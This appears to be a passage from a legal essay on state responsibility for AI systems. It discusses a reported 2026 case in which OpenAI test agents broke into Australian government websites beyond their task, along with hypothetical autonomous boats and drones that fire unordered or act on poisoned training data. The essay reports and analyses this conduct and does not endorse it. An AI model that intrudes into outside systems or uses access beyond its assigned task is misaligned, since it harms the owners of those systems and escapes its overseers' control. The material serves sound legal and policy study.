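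OpenAI apologised on 29 September and conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner, according to Smalley and Greig (2026) in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*. They counted two state bodies, in New South Wales and Victoria, among the agencies breached, but TechSpot reported that Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, had clarified that the agent accessed only public information from those bodies, and did so normally. A week later OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised in person to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. Kwon called the breaches accidental and promised to notify affected parties immediately in future, Pearlman (2026) reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*.

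The Australian government treated the incident as a matter between itself and a company. Albanese called OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set up a taskforce and asked for advice on whether to refer the case to the federal police. *OpenAI's agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) reported that he also promised "legal consequences". On 10 November the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, whose full report it kept secret, and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), citing the Guardian, reported that OpenAI would not face criminal penalties over the incident.

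No government appears to have publicly invoked international law against the United States. The prime minister's department (PM&C) wrote the review's *Terms of Reference*, which cover Australian legislation, the duties of AI firms and common global standards for reporting incidents. The terms mention neither state responsibility nor the United States.

Australia had obvious reasons not to make a claim against the United States. The harm was small, the United States was its closest ally, and, as the political scientist Michael Horowitz told Hall, "Australia wants OpenAI to be there". Its silence is therefore weak evidence that it thought the United States had done nothing wrong. That silence may still affect the law, because custom develops from the claims states make against each other.

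### What the United States owed

If Australia had brought a claim, it would have had to argue that the United States failed to prevent or stop the intrusion, and it would have had difficulty establishing most of the elements.

Jurisdiction is probably the easiest to establish. OpenAI is an American company headquartered in San Francisco, so the United States can regulate its research wherever the computers are. If the model ran on servers in the United States, there is also a territorial link.

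Knowledge is much harder to prove. Nothing public suggests that any US official knew about the Medicare intrusion in June. OpenAI itself found it only in August, and a government does not automatically know what a private company knows. The case for constructive knowledge in June is also weak, because the Hugging Face break-in that made such incidents front-page news happened in July.

Over the summer, it became foreseeable to the US government that an OpenAI agent might break into a foreign network. By September, Senator Josh Hawley was demanding answers from Altman about Hugging Face, as TechSpot reported. Smalley and Greig added that OpenAI's agents had also tried and failed to breach the US Department of Education's website. If the department's staff noticed that attempt and traced it, the government also had evidence from its own systems. But foreseeing such an incident did not mean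 knowing about the Medicare intrusion, which by then had been over for weeks and could no longer be stopped.

Australia's claim may be weakest on the seriousness of the harm. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) quoted Marles calling the impact "relatively minor", because the data were aggregated medical statistics and included no individual's records. Albanese said something similar in November. Both men were trying to reassure the public, but American lawyers would quote them. Australia could answer that an intruder had run instructions and written a file on a government server, and that a forensic investigation costs money. Most of the Tallinn experts would probably still have considered the harm too slight.

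Australia would also have to identify the right that the intrusion affected, which is difficult because lawyers disagree about whether even a state's own spying on foreign networks is unlawful.

The United States had the capacity to act. It could have required tighter isolation for tests of this kind, and its 2026 export-control order to Anthropic showed how quickly it can restrict an AI company's models. Its obligations depend on which version of the duty applies. Under the Tallinn majority's version, it owed Australia nothing before it knew of the intrusion and very little afterwards. Under a version modelled on the climate opinion, it should already have had adequate rules for risky testing in June, and failing to have them would itself be the breach.

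Once Albanese had spoken publicly, the United States could no longer claim ignorance. If it owed a duty of due diligence at all, the duty now concerned the next incident. It would have been reasonable to find out whether similar tests were still running, help Australia obtain the logs and make sure that OpenAI had fixed the problem. A government that did none of this would be in a much worse position if another agent got into another ministry. (What its response to the first complaint would show about its intentions is a separate matter.)

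On the public facts, the United States probably did not breach any duty over the June intrusion. The United States also disputes that a general duty exists. Even if Australia had won, it would have gained little because, as in Serbia's case, it could expect compensation only if it proved that proper diligence would have prevented the harm.

The information scholar Rajesh Veeraraghavan told Hall that AI companies alone should be responsible for such incidents. He does not want companies to escape responsibility because intent is unclear, but a due diligence claim against a state would not remove their liability. OpenAI could be liable for its agent, and the United States could be responsible for supervising the company poorly.

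### What is reasonable for an AI developer now

What counts as due diligence changes as people learn more about a danger. The seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea observed in 2011 that measures once diligent enough may stop being so in the light of new knowledge. A government that left agent testing to the companies in 2025 could call this reasonable, but the same choice would be harder to defend after the incidents of 2026.

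OpenAI's own repairs, none of which required a scientific breakthrough, are good evidence of what was feasible. Smalley and Greig reported that the company had blocked live internet access in the research environments concerned, so that models now see stored copies of web pages. The company also stated that its current monitoring would have detected the Australian activity and alerted staff at once. These repairs make it hard for any developer to argue that such precautions are impractical, but they do not prove that OpenAI was negligent in June, because precautions often seem obvious only after an accident.

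Practice on notification is less settled. According to Pearlman, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian inquiry that his company would have notified the government "within a matter of days or sooner". He was talking about a rival's failure, and notifying a government that quickly would be harder if the failure were Anthropic's own.

Two American state laws offer firmer benchmarks. California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general models), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. OpenAI's 30 days would be slow by either standard. Under the law of state responsibility, these laws also count as conduct of the United States, because a country's organs can belong to any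 level of government. The federal government could therefore cite them as proof of its diligence, even though it did not write them.

The two reporting laws would be less helpful than they seem, because the reports go to officials in the developer's own state and neither law was designed to warn a foreign government that someone has entered its network. California's definition of a critical incident mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so the Medicare intrusion probably fell outside it. OpenAI could have complied with the statute without telling Services Australia about the intrusion.

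Australia is considering a rule that comes closer to due diligence in international law. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) described a proposed offence that would apply when a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that ...". Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone wanted the model to break in. The review only asked officials to consider the idea, and the government plans to bring its AI legislation to parliament in 2027.

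To meet its own duty, a state would also have to enforce such laws. In *Pulp Mills* (2010), a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over river pollution, the International Court of Justice held that diligence requires vigilance in enforcing the rules against public and private operators. For military AI, Boutin argues that a state can incur responsibility even before deployment if it fails to ensure that systems are designed to comply with its obligations. For State A, this would mean inspecting the patrol boat's software as well as its permit, and having someone at the port with the authority to stop it from leaving.

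## Whether the wrong requires intent, and when a mistake excuses it

If State A's navy runs the patrol boat, the shot is State A's act whatever anyone intended. But State B must also show that the shot broke an obligation, and some obligations, such as the ban on genocide, depend on intent. Many others don't specify whether intent is required. The International Law Commission declined to set even a presumption either way, so the answer depends on the particular rule.

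State B's most serious complaint would be under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to threaten or use force against each other. The article mentions neither intent nor negligence. Lawyers rarely had to ask whether a breach requires either, because people who fire missiles usually intend to strike a target, but the question has become urgent with weapons that choose their own targets.

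State A might first object that a single shot is too minor to count. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*, would apply Article 2(4) only to sufficiently serious force, while other scholars apply it to any force. A damaged government ship and two wounded sailors would probably meet either standard.

### What a state might have to intend

Buchan distinguishes three kinds of intent that the ban on force might require.

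- Specific intent: the state meant to hit the particular target that it hit.
- Hostile intent: the state meant to use force against the country that it hit, even if it struck the wrong target there.
- General intent: the state meant to use force against somebody, even if it hit a different country by mistake.

Suppose State A's officers had ordered the boat to sink one of State B's survey ships, and the boat hit the cutter instead. The officers would have had hostile and general intent, but not specific intent. If they had been aiming at a warship from State C, they would have had only general intent. In the actual case, nobody in State A ordered any firing, so if Article 2(4) required any of these three kinds of intent, State A would not have breached it.

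The commodore's approval of the boat does not change this. One unordered shot in forty trials showed a serious risk, but one far short of the practical certainty that can count as intent.

### The argument for hostile intent

Most specialists think a state must use force intentionally to breach Article 2(4). Those who have looked at the question in detail, including Olivier Corten and Christian Henderson, generally require hostile intent. Corten reasons that using force against another state presupposes an intention to make that state do or stop doing something.

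The other arguments for requiring intent draw on related rules. The Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, the forerunner of the Charter's ban on force, condemned war "as an instrument of national policy", which a state can hardly pursue by accident. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs prohibits coercion, and in *Nicaragua* the International Court of Justice described force as a particularly obvious form of it. Henderson considers "unintentional coercion" something of a misnomer, so if using force is a form of intervention, it should require intent too. A threat of force also requires intent, and Article 2(4) bans threats and uses of force in the same sentence, which suggests that both have the same requirement.

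Buchan is not persuaded by any of this. He argues that the Charter bans force in general, whereas the Pact banned only war. The rules on force and intervention have also diverged, so that the rule on force now prohibits violence and the rule on intervention prohibits coercion, and violence need not be coercive. He also treats threats and uses of force as separate wrongs with separate conditions. That seems right, since a threat is a form of communication, while force can injure people even if no one meant to communicate anything by it.

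Given these replies, the analogies do not settle whether the wrong requires intent, so both sides look to what governments said after real mistakes.

### The embassy in Belgrade

In May 1999, during NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The crew were using an outdated map. The embassy had moved in 1996, and the CIA had reviewed the map in 1997 and 1998 without noticing the error.

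China told the UN Security Council that the bombing was "a gross violation of Chinese sovereignty" and of the conventions that protect diplomats. It did not explicitly say that the United States had broken the ban on force in Article 2(4). Supporters of the hostile-intent requirement infer that China saw no such breach, because the United States had meant to attack Yugoslavia, not China.

Buchan reads the same debate differently. China also said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy, and that this was a transgression of international law "whether deliberate or not". Russia and Iraq said that the bombing violated the UN Charter. Buchan argues that when one state bombs another's embassy, a complaint about the Charter is most naturally a complaint about force. If so, these governments did not think an unlawful use of force required hostile intent. They might have considered general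 intent sufficient, or blamed the United States for negligence over the map, but Buchan thinks they more probably held it responsible regardless of fault.

The evidence for either side is weak. Russia opposed the whole bombing campaign, which the Security Council had not authorised, so it had reasons unrelated to the embassy for invoking the Charter. Iraq was not neutral, since American aircraft were also bombing it at the time. China may have emphasised the rules on diplomats because they gave it the easier case.

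The incident also cannot show whether a state can breach the ban without any intent, because the crew intended to bomb the building and were wrong only about what it was.

### The airliner and the USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken it for an attacking fighter jet. Iran sued the United States in the International Court of Justice and argued that the shooting was deliberate. It added that any mistake would have amounted to "gross negligence and recklessness" and would not have made the shooting "any less unlawful".

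Buchan takes the first phrase as some support for the view that negligence is enough for a breach. The second phrase seems to go further, since it could mean that even a mistake made with care would be unlawful. But claimants plead alternatives so that they can win on any of them, which makes Iran's argument weak evidence of what it thought the law required. The Court never ruled on the argument because the two governments settled the case in 1996.

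Corten and Henderson's approach would not have helped the United States much here. The crew meant to fire at an Iranian military aircraft, so they meant to use force against Iran. The United States argued in its defence that the crew believed their ship was under attack, which raises the separate question of whether a mistake can justify intentional force.

In both incidents, people decided to fire, so neither is a close precedent for State A's unintended engagement, in which software alone selected the target and nobody in the navy decided to fire.

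### Responsibility for what a state should have foreseen

Buchan argues for objective responsibility, the standard from the *Caire* case. His better evidence comes from the more recent statements many governments have published on how international law applies to cyber operations, which can easily spread further than anyone intended. According to Buchan, none of these statements makes intent or negligence a condition for a use of force. Australia and New Zealand refer to effects that were "intended or reasonably expected", and the "or" is hard to reconcile with a requirement of intent. In 2012 the US State Department's legal adviser listed intent as only one of several factors.

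The Australian and New Zealand wording is stronger evidence than the other governments' silence, since officials who did not mention intent may not have been thinking about accidents. *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices* (Khotcholava, 2026) puts the number of states with published positions at only 37. The African Union has adopted a common position, which refers to "expected" effects, on behalf of its 55 members, so the practice is broader than that number suggests but still far from universal.

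Buchan also has practical reasons for not requiring intent. If the law required it, a state would not breach the ban when its defensive software malfunctioned and attacked a foreign network, or when its reconnaissance drone crashed into a foreign village. Victims would also have to prove what the state intended. Ian Brownlie, who wrote a classic book on the use of force, called a state's aggressive intent "something of a chimera".

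There is some tension in Buchan's position. He excludes minor uses of force from Article 2(4) because a breach can have very serious consequences, but one could make the same argument for excluding accidents. He meets this concern by requiring a claimant to prove causation in two steps.

The claimant must first show that the harm would not have happened but for the state's conduct. This is easy with an autonomous system, because the patrol boat could not have shot at the cutter if the navy had kept it in port, even if a hacker interfered with it on the way. The test has a gap when several states act independently. If each launches a cyber operation that could by itself disable the same network, each can say that the network would have failed anyway.

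The claimant must then show that the connection is close enough for responsibility to be fair. Norway asks whether the harm was a direct result of a cyber operation, and the United States asks whether it was a proximate result. Buchan finds directness too narrow and proximity too vague. He prefers to ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the forcible effects in the ordinary course of events. If a state flies a surveillance drone over its neighbour in a storm that forecasters had predicted, and the drone crashes into a house, the state is responsible. It would not be responsible if forecasters had predicted good weather and a freak storm had brought the drone down.

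Buchan distinguishes this from negligence. Reasonable precautions are a defence to negligence, but they do not excuse a state if the harm was foreseeable despite them. In one of his examples, a state plants malicious software in a nuclear facility's isolated network and takes reasonable steps to confine it there. A technician accidentally lets it out, and it causes damage in other countries. The state is responsible because it could foresee that such software might escape.

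In practice the two tests often give the same result. Buchan considers almost any effect of an inadequately tested system foreseeable. But if a system passed comprehensive tests that met industry standards and had resisted deception in earlier deployments, he would treat a successful deception as unforeseeable. A state that has tested its system properly is therefore far more likely to avoid responsibility, much as it would be under a negligence rule.

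Marques (2026), in *Artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace*, also favours foreseeability and applies it fairly strictly to sabotage. Data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a system learns from, is well documented, so Marques argues that a state that failed to guard against it cannot easily call the result unforeseeable. Only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the chain of causation.

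Buchan's last example is software that a state sends to copy data from a foreign network, but that decides on its own to delete the data. He argued that states should not deploy such systems unless they are reasonably confident of how the systems will behave, and should be responsible if they deploy them without that confidence. As far as he understood, the technology was not yet at that stage. In the incidents of 2026, however, OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems that nobody had asked them to attack. His argument now applies to existing systems, and a government that ignored the incidents would find it hard to claim that such behavior surprised it.

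Under this approach, State A is probably responsible for the shot, because a reasonable navy would have read the trial report as a warning. If the boat had never fired without orders in testing, State A's responsibility would depend largely on how broadly a tribunal described the harm, as it would in English private law. Buchan does not say how broad the description should be.

### When force becomes an armed attack

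Even if the shot was an unlawful use of force, State B may have no right to shoot back. Article 51 of the Charter preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and the International Court of Justice reserves that term for the gravest uses of force. Intent may matter more under Article 51 than under Article 2(4).

In *Oil Platforms*, the International Court of Justice (2003) considered American attacks on Iranian oil installations during the Iran-Iraq war. On 16 October 1987 a missile hit the *Sea Isle City*, a Kuwaiti tanker sailing under the American flag, and injured six of its crew. Three days later the US Navy almost completely destroyed one Iranian platform and severely damaged another. The United States told the Security Council that it had acted in self-defence.

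The Court required the United States to prove that Iran had fired the missile, and found the evidence insufficient. The satellite images were unclear, and nobody had recovered fragments of the missile. A Kuwaiti officer who said he had seen it pass overhead gave his statement ten years later. Iran's president had threatened to attack the United States about three months before the incident, but the Court did not accept this as proof that Iran was behind any later attack.

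The Court also considered whether this and other incidents would have amounted to an armed attack on the United States if Iran had been behind them. It doubted this partly because nobody had shown that Iran was aiming at the United States. The missile came from too far away for anyone to have aimed it at that particular ship. A mine had struck another reflagged tanker, but the United States had not proved that anyone laid it with the "specific intention of harming" that ship or other American vessels.

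Marques cites *Nicaragua* for the view that whether a use of force is an armed attack depends on its "scale and effects", not on the intention behind it. The Court has been less consistent than this suggests. In *Nicaragua* itself, it said it knew too little about the circumstances and possible motives of certain border incursions to decide whether they were armed attacks. It is also unclear whether *Oil Platforms* made intent a general requirement or treated it as relevant only to a series of scattered incidents.

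If intent is required, State B could be the victim of unlawful force and still have no right to use force in reply. That result would be sensible after a malfunction, but a strict requirement would also favour states that send weapons out to find their own targets. A drone ordered to attack any ship in a certain area is not aimed at a particular ship, yet the state that launched it could not plausibly call the attack an accident.

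### Sovereignty and intervention

Most intrusions into foreign networks cause too little harm to count as force, so victims must rely on other rules. A state can violate another's sovereignty by causing certain effects on its territory, or by interfering with functions that belong to government alone, such as holding elections. It intervenes unlawfully if it coerces another state on matters the other is entitled to decide freely, such as its foreign policy.

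In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state that uses an AI model to defend itself. Without its deployers' knowledge, the model carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She asks whether the duty to respect sovereignty contains any element of intent.

*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and the International Law of Sovereignty and Intervention* (Schmitt, 2020) concludes that a state can violate another's sovereignty without intending to. In one example, a state uses an autonomous program to map a foreign network, which lawyers generally regard as espionage and not as a wrong in itself. The program unexpectedly damages the network. If the damage is serious enough, the state has violated the other state's sovereignty, even though it intended no damage.

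Schmitt considers intent an implied requirement of unlawful intervention, because the state must be trying to deprive another state of a choice. Suppose a state's autonomous defences improve the security of a social media platform that foreign insurgents happen to use to command their forces. The insurgents benefit, but the state has not intervened, because it did not mean to help them.

Similarly, State B might stop sending cutters to the area after the shooting. State A would then have changed State B's behaviour without necessarily having tried to. State B would have a better case if it could prove that State A's navy had a policy of harassing State B's patrols, because people would have chosen that policy for a purpose even if nobody decided to fire the shot. State B would still have to show that the harassment amounted to coercion.

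The sovereignty rule is easier for a victim to use, but states disagree about what it covers. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes France and the African Union as treating any unauthorised access to a state's networks as a violation. Most Western states require physical damage, loss of functionality or interference with a governmental function. The United Kingdom does not accept that international law yet contains such a rule and relies on the ban on intervention instead. The United States has avoided taking a clear position.

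If a US intelligence agency, rather than a private company, had been running the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal, the importance of intent would have depended on which view of the law applied. On the French and African view, the entry alone would have violated Australia's sovereignty, whatever the intent. On the more common Western view, Australia would have needed to point to some damage or interference, and one small test file would probably not have been enough. On the British view, Australia would have had to prove coercion, and therefore intent, which it could hardly have done when the agent's task was to look up spending figures.

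### Acting on a mistaken belief

A state can intend an act and still be wrong about the facts, as the United States was when the *Vincennes* fired. Human rights law and the law of armed conflict can excuse an honest and reasonable mistake. Outside these fields, the law is unsettled.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* says that a reasonable mistake about the need for self-defence excuses the use of force. According to the legal scholar Marko Milanovic, several states, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan, seemed to take a similar view after the *Vincennes* incident. But in *Oil Platforms* the International Court of Justice described the requirement that self-defence be necessary as "strict and objective", which leaves little room to excuse a mistake.

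The International Law Commission was firmer about countermeasures. A state that takes them "acts at its peril", because it may be wrong in thinking that the other state broke the law. Suppose State B suspended a trade agreement with State A in response to the shooting, and then learned that a third country had hijacked the boat. If the shot was not State A's act, State B may itself be in breach of the agreement.

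Schmitt would let a mistake excuse a state only when the rule requires intent and the mistake shows it was absent. If mistakes excused states more broadly, he argues, the victim would bear the harm from someone else's error, since states owe reparation only for wrongful acts. He adds that it is more logical for a state to bear this risk when it exercises less control over the operation.

### Three accidents under water

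Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, applies the question of mistake to weapons that decide on their own that their state is under attack, and compares three standards.

Force used in mistaken self-defence is wrongful under strict liability, however careful the state was, but not under objective reasonableness if the state acted in good faith and as a reasonable state would have. Deeks tentatively considers objective reasonableness the current law. She thinks a reasonable state would carry out extra checks before deploying a system, such as requiring very high confidence in its performance, having friendly hackers attack it, and testing it against an opposing system. If states do not think reasonableness demands that much, she proposes that they adopt a higher standard, "abundance of caution", which would require these checks.

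Her scenarios use the same letters as the patrol boat case, but the facts are different. In each, State A has deployed armed underwater drones.

In the first scenario, the drones' AI is flawed. State A runs its military's standard tests on them and leaves them at sea with instructions to fire missiles if they detect an attack. When two of State B's warships pass lawfully through State A's territorial waters, the drones mistake them for an imminent threat and sink both. Under strict liability, State A has clearly committed a wrong. Under objective reasonableness it may not have, but Deeks would require State A to prove that it took proper precautions and that the error was equivalent to an honest and reasonable mistake. Deeks also thinks a reasonable state would switch the drones off after the sinking and test them thoroughly again. State A would probably fail the abundance-of-caution standard,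 because the extra checks that standard requires should have prevented the error.

In the second, State B poisons the data that State A's drones learn from. State B knows that the drones may fire at harmless objects as a result, though it does not necessarily want this. The drones mistake a State C cruise ship carrying 1,000 passengers for a warship about to attack. They fire at the ship and at a naval operations centre on State C's territory.

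Deeks's conclusion about State A's responsibility depends partly on when the poisoning happened. If it happened before State A's weapons review, State A is probably responsible, provided that reasonable security would have stopped it and reasonable tests would have exposed it. If State B interfered after the tests, State A has a better argument that it met the standard. Under an abundance-of-caution standard, State A would probably be responsible unless it had very strong cybersecurity and could not reasonably have foreseen that another state had the skill to interfere.

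State B's position depends on what it could foresee. Deeks thinks few people would call data poisoning in itself a use of force. But if State B could foresee that the drones might launch missiles, there is a stronger argument that it caused an unlawful use of force against State C. Otherwise, she sees its act as an intervention against State A.

In the third accident, two systems each follow their training. State A's drones meet State B's drones just outside State A's territorial waters and use sonar to gather information about them. State B's drones respond by jamming the sonar. State A's drones treat jamming as hostile and fire warning shots. State B's drones treat any shot in their direction as an attack and sink all of State A's drones.

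Neither state built a system that would obviously break the law. The US Navy's legal handbook even states that warning shots are not a use of force. Deeks still suggests that State A may have acted unreasonably by making jamming a trigger for shots, or by not requiring a milder warning first. She finds it hard to judge State B's response on its own. She prefers to conclude that both states acted unreasonably, because they should have foreseen that such systems would meet and escalate. Abundance of caution makes that conclusion easier to reach, because it would have required both states to test their drones against an opponent.

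Deeks applies strict liability explicitly only to the flawed drones. By the same logic, State A would be responsible to State C for the attack caused by poisoned data, unless it had some other excuse. State B would be responsible for sinking the drones unless the warning shots actually gave it a right of self-defence.

Her standards would help the patrol boat's owners only if the boat had made the same kind of mistake, for example by taking a flare from the cutter for incoming fire. A boat that shoots at propellers to keep a ship in view has not mistaken anything for an attack, so its owners could not claim mistaken self-defence. Even in the flare example, no human would have believed that the cutter was attacking. A tribunal could examine only whether the navy believed its boat would recognise an attack correctly, and whether its tests justified that belief.

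### Malfunction and sabotage as force majeure

If State A has breached a rule, it may still plead force majeure, the excuse for events that make compliance impossible. Under Article 23 of the United Nations' *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), the event must be beyond the state's control. The excuse is unavailable if the situation is due to the state's own conduct, alone or with other factors, or if the state assumed the risk.

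The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that force majeure does not cover events of an easily foreseeable kind. The excuse also does not cover a situation that a state brought about through neglect, even if the injury itself was accidental. But a state can still rely on it if it contributed to the situation unwittingly and in good faith, by doing something that looks like a mistake only in hindsight.

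The commodore had read the trial report, which weakens State A's case. The navy had already seen an unordered shot, and its decision to deploy the boat anyway contributed to this one. If the fault had never appeared before, State A could argue that it had acted in good faith, but State B would reply that compliance was never materially impossible, because the navy could have left the gun ashore.

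A navy does not gain an advantage by doing no testing and so having no reports of problems in its files. A tribunal can consider what was easily foreseeable as well as what the navy knew, and failing to test may itself be neglect.

Foreseeability also changes over time. Deeks observes that an escalation between two states' drones might have been rare enough in 2015 to count as force majeure, but has since become "eminently foreseeable" as more states use drones. The same reasoning applies to software that pursues its goal by forbidden means.

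Sabotage is a more promising excuse, because the saboteur is usually beyond the state's control. Deeks expects lawyers to disagree even when a state took reasonable precautions against hacking. Some would accept force majeure because the state did not contribute to the error, while others would say that anyone who uses autonomous weapons should foresee interference with them. The second view seems too strict as a general rule, since it would make a state responsible for an attack that no known defence could have stopped. It is more convincing if the intruder used a familiar method, or exploited a weakness the navy had known about for months and not repaired.

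State A could also argue that it had not assumed the risk. According to the Commission, a state must assume a risk unequivocally and towards those to whom it owes the obligation. Launching an unpredictable boat probably does not meet that test by itself, although it may still count as conduct that contributed to the accident.

If the plea succeeded, State A would have committed no wrong, but it might still have to pay for the cutter's repairs. Article 27 leaves open whether a state with a valid excuse must compensate others for material losses.

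The table shows what each rule requires and what happens if nobody in the state concerned wanted the harm. It includes the rules that affect how State B may respond.

| Rule | Is intent required? | Is fault, such as negligence, required? | Result if nobody wanted the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on genocide | Yes | Fault is not enough | No breach |
| Ban on intervention | Yes, by implication | Fault is not enough | No breach |
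| Ban on threatening force | Yes | Fault is not enough | No breach |
| Ban on using force | Disputed | Disputed | No breach if hostile intent is required; a breach on the objective view if the harm was foreseeable |
| Armed attack, which gives the victim a right of self-defence | Possibly | Unsettled | The victim may have no right to use force in reply |
| Force used in mistaken self-defence | No | Disputed | Possibly no breach if the mistake was reasonable |
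| Due diligence | No | Yes, a failure to take reasonable steps | A breach if officials did too little |
| Respect for sovereignty | No | No | A breach if the operation had the necessary effects |
| Countermeasures taken by mistake | No | No, on the majority view | A breach even if the mistake was reasonable |

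## What a legal finding tells an adversary about intent

State B can often prove that State A broke the law without learning whether anyone in State A wanted the cutter hit. State B still needs to know, because an ordered shot may be the first of several. State A will probably say the shot was an accident whether or not someone ordered it. Marques notes that accused states have often pleaded misunderstanding, misidentification or operational error, and opaque software makes such pleas harder to check.

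### Signals and indices

The political scientist Robert Jervis's *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), a study of how governments judge each other's intentions, distinguishes signals from indices. A signal is an act or statement meant to convey intent, and a dishonest state may be able to produce the same one. An index is evidence that an observer trusts in the belief that the sender cannot manipulate it. Snyder's profile, *Robert Jervis*, describes indices as too costly to fake, or too much a part of what the state fundamentally is.

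State A's apology is a signal. If State B's intelligence service overhears the boat's operators swearing in surprise as the gun fires, their reaction is an index, provided that State A did not know anyone was listening. If it did know, the operators may have been acting, so the value of an index depends on how good the observer's reasons are for thinking that nobody staged it.

Snyder equates the two ideas with what scholars now call cheap talk and costly signals. The match is loose, since an operator loses nothing by swearing, but a signal's cost is a common reason to believe it. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) describes two ways leaders can make a signal costly. They can sink costs at the outset, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that audiences at home will punish them for breaking.

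*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more kinds of cost. Installment costs fall due later whatever happens, like the upkeep of a foreign base. A state pays reducible costs now but can offset them later by doing what it said it would do. In Quek's experiments, all four kinds could make a signal more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low.

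Much of this research concerns threats, whereas State A, if innocent, wants to show that it means no harm. It could sink costs by paying for the cutter's repairs at once, or tie its hands by announcing that it will withdraw every armed boat if another one fires. It could also take on a reducible cost by depositing money with a neutral bank and getting it back after a year without a shot.

Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that reassurance is systematically harder than showing resolve. A credible signal has to leave a dishonest sender worse off, but it need not do the same to an honest one. A state making a threat can often find such a signal. The best-known reassuring signals, however, leave even states with good intentions worse off, because they make the sender more vulnerable. If State A hands over the boat's logs, State B may learn what the boat can see and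 how to blind it. An innocent State A might refuse for that reason alone.

Yoder adds that a rising power has an incentive to look peaceful until it is stronger. If State A is building boats quickly, its good behaviour this year is weak evidence of what it will do with a larger fleet.

### An argument for relying on the law

A legal finding looks like a promising index, because a judge does not work for State A and the rules existed before the shot. An optimistic official in State B might argue as follows:

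1. State B needs to know whether anyone in State A meant the boat to fire.
2. The rules of state responsibility give a public answer about State A's part in the shot.
3. That answer varies with whether anyone meant the boat to fire.
4. The answer comes before State B has to respond.
5. State A cannot manipulate the answer.

Conclusion: State B can use legal findings as evidence of intent.

The table tests the last four premises against the findings that State B might obtain in the different versions of the case.

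| Finding | Is it public? | Does it vary with intent? | Does it come in time? | Can State A manipulate it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The navy ran the boat | Yes | No | Usually | Hardly |
| The boat exceeded its authority | Only if State A releases the orders | Barely | Rarely | Yes, because it writes the orders |
| State A instructed the contractor | Seldom | Yes, if the instruction was to fire | Rarely | Yes, by keeping the real instruction off paper |
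| State A had effective control | Seldom | Partly | Rarely | Yes, by keeping its distance |
| State A adopted the shot | Yes | Only as regards its attitude afterwards | Often | Yes, because it chooses its words |
| State A's officials lacked diligence | Partly, through witnesses and port records | Slightly | Sometimes | Partly |
| State A broke a rule that requires intent | Yes, if a court rules | Yes | Rarely | Partly, by withholding evidence |

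No finding passes all four tests. The finding that the navy ran the boat comes closest, but it would be the same whatever the intent behind the act, which is what State B wants to know.

### What State B needs to know

The first premise is mostly right, though State B can claim the cost of repairs without knowing State A's intent. It needs to know the intent to predict what State A will do next, and even then, whether State A meant the act is a rather crude question.

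*Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) describes an incident in which a third party disguises a cyber operation against a state's nuclear command systems, and the victim mistakes it for the start of a rival's attack. No single label fits this incident, because the third party acted deliberately but the rival did nothing. State B could make a similar mistake if a hacker fired the gun.

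A true answer might also reassure State B less than it hopes. If nobody ordered the shot but the commodore had read the trial report and sent the boat anyway, the same thing could happen next month. State B would want to know what State A has done about its other boats, and a finding about intent would not cover that.

State B's officials may disagree about what counts as evidence of intent. Yarhi-Milo argues that perceptual biases and organisational interests affect which indicators observers treat as credible, so political leaders and intelligence services interpret the same adversary differently. A prime minister might care most about what State A's president said on the telephone, while analysts focus on how many boats State A has deployed. Neither group will necessarily look for a judgment on attribution.

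### Findings that come too late

International courts are slow. In *Oil Platforms*, the United States struck back three days after the missile hit, and the judgment came 16 years later. In *Corfu Channel*, judgment came more than two years after the explosions. State B's cabinet will probably meet on the night of the incident, long before a court could rule.

Many disputes never reach a court. State B's foreign ministry can publish a legal opinion, but outsiders will reasonably treat it as one party's statement. It may persuade allies who trust State B's evidence. State B can learn nothing from it about State A's intentions, because State B's lawyers based it on what State B already knew.

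Responsibility for the navy's boat is an exception, because State B can identify the boat by its hull number without a court. State A may even admit that the boat is its own. Findings about a contractor take much longer, because State A or the contractor holds the contracts, messages and control-room recordings needed as evidence. State B therefore usually has to wait longer for an answer when the question has more to do with intent.

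### The navy's boat in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose State B's analysts consider what State A might gain from the shot and estimate a probability of 0.4 that someone in State A ordered it.

*Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats* (Sterbenz and Trager, 2019) offers a simple model for thinking about such gains, in which a state is willing to fight if its chance of winning, multiplied by the value of what is at stake, exceeds its losses from fighting. Autonomous weapons cut those losses sharply for a strong state facing a weak one, but much less if the opponent can still do serious damage in return. The analysts should therefore be more suspicious if State B has no means of hitting back.

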